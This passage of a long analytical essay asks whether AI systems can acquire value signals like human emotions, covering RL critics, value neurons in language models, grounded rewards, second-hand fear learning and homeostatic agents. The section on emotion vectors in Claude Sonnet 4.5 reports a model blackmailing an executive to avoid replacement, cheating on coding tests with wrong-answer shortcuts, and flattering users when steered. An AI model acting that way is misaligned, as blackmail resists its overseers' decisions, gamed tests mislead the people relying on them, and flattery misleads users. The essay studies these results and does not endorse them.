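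Sutskever thinks that emotions, which evolution hard-coded, modulate the human value function. He thinks they work in so many settings because they are fairly simple, whereas complex mechanisms can be very useful but in fewer settings. He gives hunger as a possible failure, because it misleads people who are surrounded by food. His best illustration is a teenager learning to drive, who senses immediately how badly it is going and can drive after about ten hours, without anybody scoring each turn of the wheel.

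However, he also said that anything people can do with a value function they can do without one, "just more slowly". He thinks the more basic problem is that models generalize much worse than people do. If so, adding a value function would not give a model good judgment. But slowness matters a great deal when mistakes are serious, because the woman could not lose her savings ten thousand times in order to learn, as a simulated agent can.

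### Whether training has changed since then

Sutskever's remark fairly described most published work in 2025. The earlier method of training language models on human ratings used a value function, called a critic in this role. The critic was typically a copy of the language model that output a single number, according to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026). The open-source community largely gave up critics after DeepSeek's R1 model did well without one, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026).

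DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1 and the average is 0.25, the program makes every word of that answer somewhat more likely. The average serves as a rough value estimate, and the difference from it as a prediction error. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. But the program calculates a new average for each group, so it keeps no lasting estimate. It also gives the whole answer one score, even if a single step ruined it.

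Some researchers were working on better critics in 2025, and in 2026 others brought critics back for agents that carry out long tasks. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on one attempt per task, so there is no group to average and a critic has to estimate the expected reward. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that such a critic starts out uncalibrated unless it is trained beforehand. At Mistral AI, Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic information that the model couldn't see, such as the completed grid of a Sudoku puzzle. Models trained with this critic did best in all four experiments.

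Wei and colleagues used more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to test when a critic is worth having. The critic generally helped when each update used few attempts. With more attempts per update, GRPO usually caught up and then needed less computation. On longer and more complex tasks, it needed more attempts per update to catch up. In the longest episodes with a simulated running robot, two of the three critic-based versions were still ahead at 65,536 attempts per update, the largest number tested. Most of these results support Sutskever's view that a value function mainly saves effort.

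In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a serious defect in the critics themselves. They paused a language model partway through an answer, had it finish many times from that point, and counted how often it succeeded. The chance of success often rose or fell sharply from one step to the next, while the critic's estimate hardly changed.

Part of the explanation is that ordinary training gives the critic the same target, the final reward R, at every position in the answer. If v₁ to v_T are the critic's estimates at the T positions and v̄ is their average, then the average squared error has two parts:

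(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

The last part grows whenever the estimates differ from one another, so training pushes them together. The critic can then learn to tell good answers from bad ones but miss the step where a good answer went wrong. A person with this defect would know that the loan had been a disaster but not whether the mistake was trusting the man or lending without a contract. Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three well-separated positions per answer, which cut the critic's error by 36% early in the answer, 11% in the middle and 21% near the end.

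Value functions have regained a place in published research. It is harder to tell what the largest developers do, because they publish few details of their training. A critic is normally a training tool, and developers release the language model without it. The Go program AlphaGo, however, used its value network while choosing moves. That is closer to a somatic marker, which acts at the moment of choice. A language model released without its critic would need something similar in its own weights.

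### Value signals inside language models

There is some evidence that such signals exist. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave simple reward-learning problems to Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text. The model learned to solve them from the rewards in its prompt. The researchers then separated its internal activity into simpler components and found some that closely matched temporal difference errors. By altering these components, they showed that the components helped cause the model's estimates.

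This partly answers Sutskever's doubt about pre-training, since learning to predict text can produce machinery for comparing outcomes with expectations. But all the rewards in these problems were in the text the model was reading, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had a lasting history of outcomes for this machinery to use.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals in a model's ordinary reasoning. They trained a small network to predict whether the model's answer would be right, using the model's internal activity before it began to answer. The predictions were about as good when the network used less than 1% of the model's neurons, which the researchers named value neurons. They also found "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that signal prediction errors. These tracked changes in the model's chance of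 success as it reasoned. One became more active when the model found a crucial step in a problem and less active when the model made a logical mistake.

Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. When they switched off the same number of neurons at random, it scored 74.6%. Switching off the value neurons in one of these layers hardly affected the model's recall of facts. In another experiment, they used the dopamine neurons to choose among four candidate next steps. Three models averaged 72.3% on the mathematics test this way, against 66.1% when the choice was random.

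The case for a built-in value function is still fairly weak. The value neurons predicted success with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but question length alone scored 0.62. Xu and colleagues describe the experiments that switched these neurons off as preliminary. One of their worries is that they may have picked neurons with unusually strong activity, which could be important for other reasons.

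"Value" in this work also means the chance of getting an answer right, which is a narrow sense of things going well. The damage also differs from Elliot's. The model lost the ability to do mathematics but could still recall facts, whereas Elliot could still reason after his operation but was unable to run his life. A closer match would be a group of neurons whose removal made a model's decisions worse without changing its test scores.

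### Rewards from what actually happens

A model's reward history can also be a poor record of consequences because of where the rewards come from. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to what they call human prejudgement. For example, an expert rates a model's health advice before anybody has followed it, so the reward depends on the expert's opinion and not on the patient's health. Similarly, a rater may approve a loan recommendation because it sounds sensible, and the reward stays the same even if the borrower disappears a year later.

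David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which measure an action's effects in the world. People can still supply these rewards. A user who has eaten a cake can report whether it tasted good, which is better evidence about the recipe than an expert's opinion of it. Other grounded rewards include exam results, profits and resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton also want agents to have long streams of experience, so that an assistant could follow somebody's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice.

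They think value functions will matter more in this setting. Training on human ratings made value functions less necessary, because experts supplied the judgments that a machine would otherwise need to learn. An agent whose actions take months to produce results needs to estimate how well it is doing in the meantime.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems in a formal language, as its main example of learning from experience. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows how far a system can get on its own experience. But a computer can check a formal proof immediately and with certainty, and no comparable check exists for a decision about whom to trust.

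Grounded rewards would make a machine's record much more like the woman's, because the outcomes would be real and would follow from the machine's own acts. An agent that learned this way would also need to keep learning after its release, which most language models don't do.

### One number and many feelings

Reward puts every outcome on a single scale, but human feelings vary in more ways than that. Moerland and colleagues report that psychologists have proposed anywhere from two to 18 basic emotions, each with its own tendency to act. Other theories describe feelings by how pleasant and how intense they are, but anger and disgust are hard to tell apart on those two scales, and would be at least as hard to tell apart on one. Sutskever may also underestimate this variety when he calls emotions simple.

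A defender of learned reward can reply that what a system learns may be much richer than the signal it learns from. Many reinforcement learners estimate a separate value for each action in each situation. Suppose a swindler takes the woman's money one day and she insults a friend on another, and both events get a reward of −500. The action with the highest value might be to call the bank after the fraud and to apologize after the insult. The learner would respond differently to two losses of the same size, which is much of what separate emotions do for people.

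This reply works, but the learner has to acquire all these values by trial and error. Fear makes a person back away from a danger they have never met. A learner without fear or something like it has to rely on the new danger resembling an old one.

An engineer could also have the system keep separate estimates for each option, perhaps for money, health and friendship. The system would still have to weigh them against each other to choose one option, as people do. In Damasio's account, the marker is mostly an alarm or an incentive, and one number per option seems enough for that. One number is less adequate for deciding how to repair a loss, or for losses that no gain can make up for, like those of Haugeland's farmer and snake.

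Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about single numbers, citing the hypothesis that one reward, pursued effectively in a rich environment, could be enough to produce broad intelligence because even a simple goal may require many skills there. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, supports a small part of this hypothesis. It developed new strategies for chess and Go from the results of games against itself, but only in games where the result is not in dispute.

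### Who decides what counts as good

The rules of the card game determine the reward, but elsewhere a designer has to choose it, and a bad choice of reward will produce a bad record. An adviser rewarded for the amount of money its client keeps will learn to recommend against every loan, including one the client might reasonably want to make to a sister who badly needs the money and may never repay it.

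Evolution set people's drives, so a reward's outside origin isn't a problem in itself. Moving the reward inside the system doesn't help much, either. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) does this by freezing a trained critic and using its estimates as the only reward for further training. But that critic learned from an automatic check of mathematical answers, so the designers' original choice of reward still determines what the system learns to value.

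Silver and Sutton suggest that the reward could adapt. For example, if a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's later satisfaction would correct the mixture. They think this could catch many mistakes before much harm is done, though they don't claim it would catch all of them. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how the process would work, including which observations should become rewards and which reward should take priority when two conflict. People use practical judgment to settle questions like these, so the proposal seems to rely on the ability it is meant to produce.

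Sutskever sees a different problem in how companies choose rewards. He has heard that they all have teams producing new training tasks, and suspects that the teams take inspiration from the tests they want the next model to pass. He compares the resulting model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and thinks a student who does very well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. If he is right, a model could have an enormous reward history that consists mostly of exams, which would prepare it poorly for choosing a business partner.

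### How much the brain-damage case can support

Sutskever used a patient without emotions to suggest what AI systems might lack, but the evidence from such patients is too unclear to support this. He said a stroke or an accident had removed all the man's emotions without affecting his intelligence, but real injuries are rarely that selective. Elliot's damage extended beyond the vmPFC, so it may have impaired some other process for comparing options as well as his emotions.

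The man's two symptoms also suggest different faults. He spent hours choosing socks, as if every option had about the same value, and put money into a terrible business, as if one option had too high a value, like deck B after nine cards. A value function could fail in either way, so the comparison fits both symptoms but doesn't explain why one man had both.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the case. It takes the man, who was still fine in many ways, as a sign of how robust evolution's work can be. The case is ambiguous enough to allow this reading too.

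Defenders of learned reward can make their main point without the patient's case, because the deck learner comes to prefer D to B whatever went wrong in the patient's brain. But without that case, they have less reason to think that people use a value function when they judge well. If emotions modulate the human value function, as Sutskever suggests, then a machine could have accurate estimates and still lack whatever adjusts them in people. It would probably do very well at the card game, which requires only accurate estimates.

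## The case that human text already carries the record

A language model may not need its own history of outcomes if it can use other people's. For centuries people have written down what they did, how it turned out and often how it felt, in court records, novels, letters and customer complaints. To predict such text well, a model has to learn that a story in which a woman lends her savings to a charming man with a vague plan tends to end badly, and that she will probably feel ashamed as well as lose the money. On this view, the model learns how people value outcomes without living through the events.

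On this argument, the model's record still lacks one feature of the human record, because the outcomes did not follow from the model's own acts. The model learned from a report, like a friend who hears about the woman's loss. Psychologists have tested how well people learn this way.

### Fear learned at second hand

People often fear things that have never hurt them. In 2004, the psychologists Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared three ways of learning a fear. Some subjects received electric shocks when they saw a particular face, some watched another person receive the shocks, and some only heard that a shock would come with the face. The researchers then measured how much the subjects sweated when the face appeared.

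All three groups reacted when they could see the face clearly. In other trials, the researchers used backward masking, showing the face for a fraction of a second and then replacing it with another picture before the viewer could notice it. *Social modulation of decision-making*, a review of research on people and other animals, reports that people who had received or watched the shocks still reacted to the masked face, but people who had only heard about the shocks did not.

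Words alone can therefore make people's bodies react to a danger they have never experienced, but apparently only when they know they are looking at it. This limit could matter for practical judgment, because someone deciding about a loan may react to a hesitation in the borrower's voice that she hasn't consciously noticed, and a friend's advice might not prepare her to do that. A language model learns from text, so it seems comparable to the people who were only told about the shocks. The comparison is loose, though, because it isn't clear what would count as a masked face for a model that processes every word it receives.

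When people can see a danger, how they learned about it seems to matter less for what they do. Simon Dymond and colleagues (2012) found that people avoided a threat about as often after learning of it from instructions as after learning of it directly. Andy Field and colleagues told children about an unfamiliar creature with huge fangs for eating children. The children said they were afraid of it, and they also reacted physically and kept away from it.

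A patient known as SP, who had damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, had the opposite problem from the people who reacted to a masked face. She saw a blue square several times together with a mild shock, and she sweated normally at the shock but never at the square. When the researchers showed her this result, she said she had known from the beginning that the square meant a shock, and she had been right. She had an accurate record in words but no bodily reaction to the square. If a task required only knowing about the shock, she could presumably have avoided it as well as anyone.

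Brain imaging suggests that watching something happen is closer to experiencing it than hearing about it is. In *Learning fears by observing others*, the amygdala was active both when people watched someone else have an unpleasant experience and when they later faced a similar situation themselves. But the observers had bodies, and they had a reason to pay attention because they knew they would get the same treatment. A model that processes an account of a swindle isn't about to lose money, so this experiment gives only limited support to the idea that it could learn as the observers did.

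*Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* describes another imaging experiment, in which some people had to learn by trial and error which picture signalled something unpleasant, while others also received instructions. The signals switched three times, and the researchers told the instructed group about each switch. The instructions shaped learning in the striatum, which is involved in learning from reward, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, but not in the amygdala. Words can therefore influence a region that overlaps the vmPFC, even if the amygdala still learns only from what happens.

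Second-hand learning may also help people learn faster from their own experience. In *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, some people watched a frightened person before going through the same procedure, while others watched a calm person or nobody. Those who had watched the frightened person seemed to startle more strongly at the danger signal afterwards, though the researchers call their findings tentative. A language model that learns first from text and later from reward follows roughly the same order.

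### What a description leaves out

In these experiments, one face or picture simply meant a shock. Most practical decisions involve odds, and people treat odds differently when they read about them than when they experience them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students a set of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money.

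In one problem, people chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the people who read a description of the options, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned about the options by clicking.

Much of the difference came from luck in sampling. Of the 25 people who explored this problem by clicking, 12 saw the large loss less often than its probability implied. All 12 gambled, compared with only six of the other 13. (The gamble closely resembles deck B in the Iowa Gambling Task.) Across the six problems, people typically clicked the two buttons only about 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

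People also gave more weight to recent clicks. Hertwig and colleagues could predict 59% of choices correctly from the average payoffs in the first half of what each person had seen, and 75% from those in the second half. The deck learner with a fixed learning rate also gives more weight to recent payoffs, and a rare loss is unlikely to be recent.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap remains after accounting for luck. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Craig Fox and Liat Hadar, who suggested that small samples explain the gap. If so, the two groups had different information, and a complete enough text could give a reader everything that experience does. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events for other reasons as well. If they are right, a reader and a person with experience could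 have the same facts and still choose differently.

In this problem, the description was more informative than experience, because everyone who read it learned about the large loss. But people who read about odds tend to make the opposite mistake, choosing as if rare events were more likely than they are. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child. The parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. Their doctor has the same statistic but has also vaccinated many children who were fine. A description can state the rare event in a few words, but it can't easily convey the thousands of uneventful cases.

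One person's experience is a small sample and will often miss rare disasters, but text combines the experience of millions of people, some of whom have been through one. A model trained on that text should at least have learned that such disasters can happen.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence that a model learns valuations as well as facts from text comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity for emotion vectors, which are directions that correspond to emotion concepts.

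The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through what the character did, said, thought or physically felt.

The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. This activity is a long list of numbers for each piece of text, and they averaged the lists to get one vector for each emotion:

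vector for "desperate" = average activity in desperate stories − average activity across all the emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion. The resulting vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was, and this closely matched people's own ratings of emotions, with a correlation of 0.81. They don't find this surprising, because a much simpler analysis of the words might show the same pattern.

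A more informative test varies the dose of a painkiller. A user writes cheerfully that they have just taken some Tylenol, their pain is gone, and they would like help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before the model began its reply. The user expresses no fear in either version. The model has connected the number with a danger that only people have ever faced, and it represents that danger with the same vector as a character's terror in a story.

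### What happened when researchers changed the vectors

Activity in a vector might only reflect the subject of the conversation, without affecting what the model does. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues used a method called steering, in which they added the vectors to the model's internal activity, or subtracted them, while it was running.

The researchers first tested the model's preferences among 64 activities by comparing them in pairs and giving each an Elo score, a type of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that increased the activity of the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that did so for the "hostile" vector tended to score lower. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's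 score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

The researchers then tested for bad behaviour. In one test, the model acts as a company's email assistant and discovers that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It can blackmail him or leave him alone. In another, the model has to write code that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest method can, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that gives wrong answers on other lists. The table shows the results of adding or subtracting a vector at 5% of the normal size of the model's activity.

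| Change to the model | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The effect on cheating extended beyond the list task. Across seven impossible programming tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly increased. The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model because the finished version too often identified the scenario as a test.

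Some of the other results look more like somatic markers. When the researchers suppressed the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed more often and expressed few moral reservations. The vector had apparently been working as an alarm. When they increased desperation on the list task, the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation in its writing, so the desperation resembled one of Damasio's covert markers.

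The model also seems to have learned from human writing some of the variety in emotions that a single reward number leaves out. Both "happy" and "sad" made blackmail less common, though they should have had opposite effects if only pleasantness mattered. A little anger made blackmail more common, but a great deal led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten the executive with.

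Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, so pleasant emotions didn't always improve its judgment. Subtracting them made it harsher. For example, one user claimed to paint disasters before they happened. The unmodified model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the claim, but with the "loving" vector increased, it encouraged the belief.

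### How much of a record this is

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that the term does not imply subjective experience. They don't address whether a language model could have such experience. They point out that human emotions involve heart rate and hormones, which the model lacks, and that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and any character in a story. The vectors mostly track whatever matters for the next few words, whereas human emotions last. A separate search for a lasting emotional state in the model found no convincing evidence of one. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether the model's emotional computations can teach us anything about those in brains.

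None of this prevents the vectors from doing some of a marker's work, since a marker can be covert. The lack of a lasting mood may not matter much either. In Damasio's account, only the link has to last. A model can similarly keep a link in its weights and produce the emotion concept again when the text calls for it. (Some researchers have tried feeding emotion vectors back into a model as a memory of its own past outcomes, which is a different matter from inheriting them.)

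A bigger gap is that the experiments show the parts of a consequence-record separately. The painkiller test shows a link between a situation and a bad outcome. The blackmail and coding tests show that emotion concepts can bias choices, but the researchers turned the emotion up or down whether or not the situation called for it. These tests didn't show that a fear the model had learned from accounts of other people's losses led it to make a better decision. The preference experiment comes closest, because each activity's description produced the emotion by itself, and changing that emotion changed the preference. But practical judgment involves much more than a preference between two short descriptions.

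### What people do not write down

If a model's record of consequences comes from text, it has the same gaps as the text. People write more about what is unusual. Suppose 1,000 people lend money to a friend and 100 of them are never repaid. If half of those 100 write about it, and 1% of the others do, there will be 50 accounts of loss and nine of repayment. A model that learned only from these accounts would estimate that such loans go wrong about 85% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. More text of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

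The bias can also run the other way, since a founder whose gamble succeeded is more likely to publish a memoir than one who went bankrupt. Text includes statistics that could correct both errors, and a developer could add more, such as a bank's loan repayment records. But the students who read exact odds still seemed to give rare events too much weight, and a model trained on what such people write may have learned to do the same.

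Text tends to separate choices from their outcomes. The email in which someone agrees to a loan and the court filing from two years later are different documents, and a model may have no way to tell that they belong together. A memoir does join the two, but its author knows how things turned out and tends to describe the warning signs as clearer than they were. Someone who lives through both the choice and its outcome connects them automatically.

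The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that nobody can put into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, and the healthy players' sense of which decks were risky in the Iowa Gambling Task is another. But people can often pass on a verdict they can't explain. The players could still write "stay away from A and B", and anyone who read that would play well. Like the deck learner's estimates, though, the note wouldn't help with a fifth deck.

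The objection that people can't put some of their skills into words is weaker when the skill produces text. Most people can't state the rules of grammar, but they follow them when they write, and language models have learned grammar from what they wrote. A model could learn tact the same way, from thousands of tactful letters. But it can't learn a skill this way if the skill leaves little trace in writing, such as judging from a man's face and voice whether he intends to repay a loan. Practical judgment relies on both kinds of skill, so a model that learns only from text should do noticeably worse where the second kind matters.

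### Caution in words only

A model that has learned from cautious people may have learned only how they talk. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. People write about their clothes, and the model did too, though it had neither clothes nor a body. A model that says "I've learned to be careful about lending money" could likewise be repeating the kind of thing people write without having learned to be careful.

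The steering experiments count against the idea that all emotional language in a model is empty in this way. If emotion concepts affected only the model's tone, changing them would have made its emails more anxious or more relaxed without changing how often it resorted to blackmail. But the same experiments also give a reason to distrust what a model writes about itself. The model with added desperation sounded composed while it cheated, so a model that imitates careful writing might still be reckless, which makes it harder to test.

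Human writing also contains many different sets of valuations. It includes the opinions of careful bankers and reckless gamblers, and a model can write convincingly as either. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author, with the assistant as one of its characters. The model has therefore inherited something closer to a collection of other people's records than a single record, and something has to determine which of them guides its choices.

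A language model seems to get most of its valuations from human text, and the training that follows seems to adjust some of them. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the version that had only been trained to predict text. The two had similar patterns of emotion and mostly similar preferences, which supports the view that these emotions and preferences came largely from human writing. The main exception was harmful activities, which the finished model consistently liked less. Its emotional responses were also gloomier and more subdued.

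## The case for simulated and artificial bodies

A language model can learn from human text that losing one's savings is bad, but it has no savings or anything else of its own that a bad outcome could use up. Some researchers try to fill this gap by giving a machine a condition it has to maintain, such as a number in a simulation or the state of a physical robot. If this is enough, an AI system that isn't alive could still build up a record of how outcomes affected it.

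### Reward that depends on need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides in advance what earns a reward. If a meal always earns 3 points, the learner will keep eating as long as there is food. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) let the reward depend on what the agent needs at the time.

Their agent has one or more homeostatic variables, which are internal quantities, such as energy, that it must keep near a set point to go on functioning. The drive, D, measures how far the agent is from its set points. An outcome earns a reward if it reduces the drive:

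r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

Here D_t is the drive before the outcome and D_{t+1} is the drive after it. The constant β scales the rewards. The 2014 paper leaves it out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, β is 1, and the drive is the distance from 10. A meal adds 3 units of energy.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
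|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The same meal is good for a hungry agent and bad for one that is nearly full. A learner that kept one number for each option, as the deck learner does, would do badly because the average reward for past meals poorly predicts the reward for the next one. The agent has to learn the value of a meal at each level of energy.

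With simple distance, a meal earns +3 at both energy 4 and energy 2, even though the agent needs it more at 2. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer drives that grow faster than the distance. If the drive is the distance squared, the meal earns 27 at energy 4 and 39 at energy 2.

Squaring also makes the agent risk-averse. At energy 4, it prefers a certain meal of 3 units to an even chance of 6 units or nothing, which earns 18 on average, although both options supply the same average amount of food. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) lists risk aversion among the behaviours that follow from the theory.

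They also mention a suggestion that people's financial goals work like set points. If the woman in the loan example wants 10 units of savings, losing 3 brings a reward of −9 when she has all 10, but −39 when she has only 5. This seems right about people, but, as with the trading program's fund, it doesn't require a body.

With several variables, the drive combines the distances:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

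Each h is a variable's present level and each h* is its set point. If n is 4 and m is 2, the formula gives the squared distance from the set point when only energy is off. If the agent is also 6 units short of water, the meal at energy 4 earns about 14 instead of 27, because food doesn't reduce its thirst. The reward is still a single number, but an agent that senses each variable separately can tell hunger from thirst. This partly answers the complaint that reward carries too little information about what is wrong.

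### Acting before the need arises

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that collects as much discounted reward as possible also keeps its discounted drive as low as possible. The algebra is short. If γ is the discount, as in ordinary value learning, and β is 1, then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing its later drives. This holds only if later rewards are discounted. Without a discount, an agent that starved from energy 10 down to 1 and then ate its way back to 10 would lose 9 points and regain 9, scoring the same as an agent that had stayed at 10 throughout.

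An agent of this kind can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after the same distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up at the cue kept them closer to their set point later.

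This resembles Damasio's body loop, since a cue triggers a bodily change because of what followed that cue in the past. However, the animals' response corrects their temperature directly, while a somatic marker influences a choice between options.

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out another weakness of the 2014 model. An agent's internal state stayed the same while it did nothing, so it could reach its set point once and never act again. The agents in the 2021 paper use up their resources all the time and have to rest when they are tired.

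### A classifier that affects its own learning

People keep an ordinary robot's wires connected, supply the right current and maintain a suitable temperature. The robot never has to look after itself, so according to Science News it doesn't need feelings. Man and Damasio start from this observation in proposing a soft robot that could sense and repair its own injuries.

Damasio has sometimes insisted on soft materials, but in a Science News interview, *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, he said that putting something homeostatic into a computer, so that it could sense deviations, would be a step towards giving it feelings.

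*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* also predicts that such machines would work better across a range of environments. A programmer can test this without deciding whether a machine feels anything. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested it in *Need is All You Need* with a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits.

At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" or reject the digit in front of it. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered the network's own learning rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raised it. The network first measured its accuracy on recent examples at both the current rate and the changed rate, and it ingested the digit if the changed rate gave better accuracy.

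The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every image of a 0 counted as a 9 and every 9 as a 0. This also reversed the effects of those images on the network. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted randomly, and ran each 20 times.

With no swaps, the network with the constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate with up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The results were similar for pictures of clothing. When calm and volatile periods alternated, the homeostatic network raised its learning rate in the volatile periods but mostly failed to lower it afterwards.

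The advantage at 500 swaps is impressive, but vulnerability may not explain it. A network could run the same test on recent examples and then set its own rate directly, without any digits affecting it. It would probably do at least as well, since it could raise or lower the rate at any time. The experiment didn't test such a network. The researchers also didn't compare their network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically, though they argue that such methods rely on information that goes out of date when the labels change.

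Man and colleagues compare the digits to cups of coffee and beer, which a drinker has to tell apart to stay alert. A drinker who mistakes beer for coffee still gets drowsy. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the learning rate moves in the direction the network's own label predicts, even when the label is wrong. The network can harm itself by setting a poor learning rate, but misreading a digit never has an effect different from the one it predicted.

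### Agents with coupled needs

Man and Damasio want robots to have empathy, which would be an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and those of others. Yoshida and Man (2025) built such a link into simulated agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. The agents again helped a partner only when their own drives included the partner's.

In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has no other supply. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The researchers then coupled the two agents by adding half the partner's drive to that of the agent with the food:

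D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner

With this coupling, feeding a hungry partner lowers the first agent's drive by about 1.47. Without it, feeding the partner does not lower that drive and takes up a turn the first agent could have used to eat.

Without the coupling, the partner's starvation ended the run for both agents, but a new run began, so the agent with the food suffered no lasting loss. With the coupling, it fed the partner often and both survived for long periods. When it could also observe the partner's energy, it passed food more often when the partner needed it.

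In a later version, the agent had to carry food along a row of squares and could no longer observe its partner's energy directly. It saw only an "expression", five numbers that depended on the partner's energy. The agent had the same kind of expression, so it could learn what the numbers meant from its own states and apply this to its partner. The table shows how many steps the pairs survived on average.

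| Agent with the food | After learning from its own expressions | Without this learning |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the partner's energy, but has no coupling | 342 | 295 |
| Has coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Has both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

This suggests that a body could help a system infer others' internal states from its own, a use that has little to do with stakes. A woman who has been nervous herself may recognize nervousness in a man who wants a loan. But the method worked in the simulation because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A robot might learn very little about a person's internal states from its own.

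The researchers chose the weight of the coupling. They could also have rewarded the first agent for its partner's energy without giving it any energy of its own. That agent would then have had no reason to keep the food, so the experiments don't show that an agent needs a body before it will help.

### A body whose damage lasts

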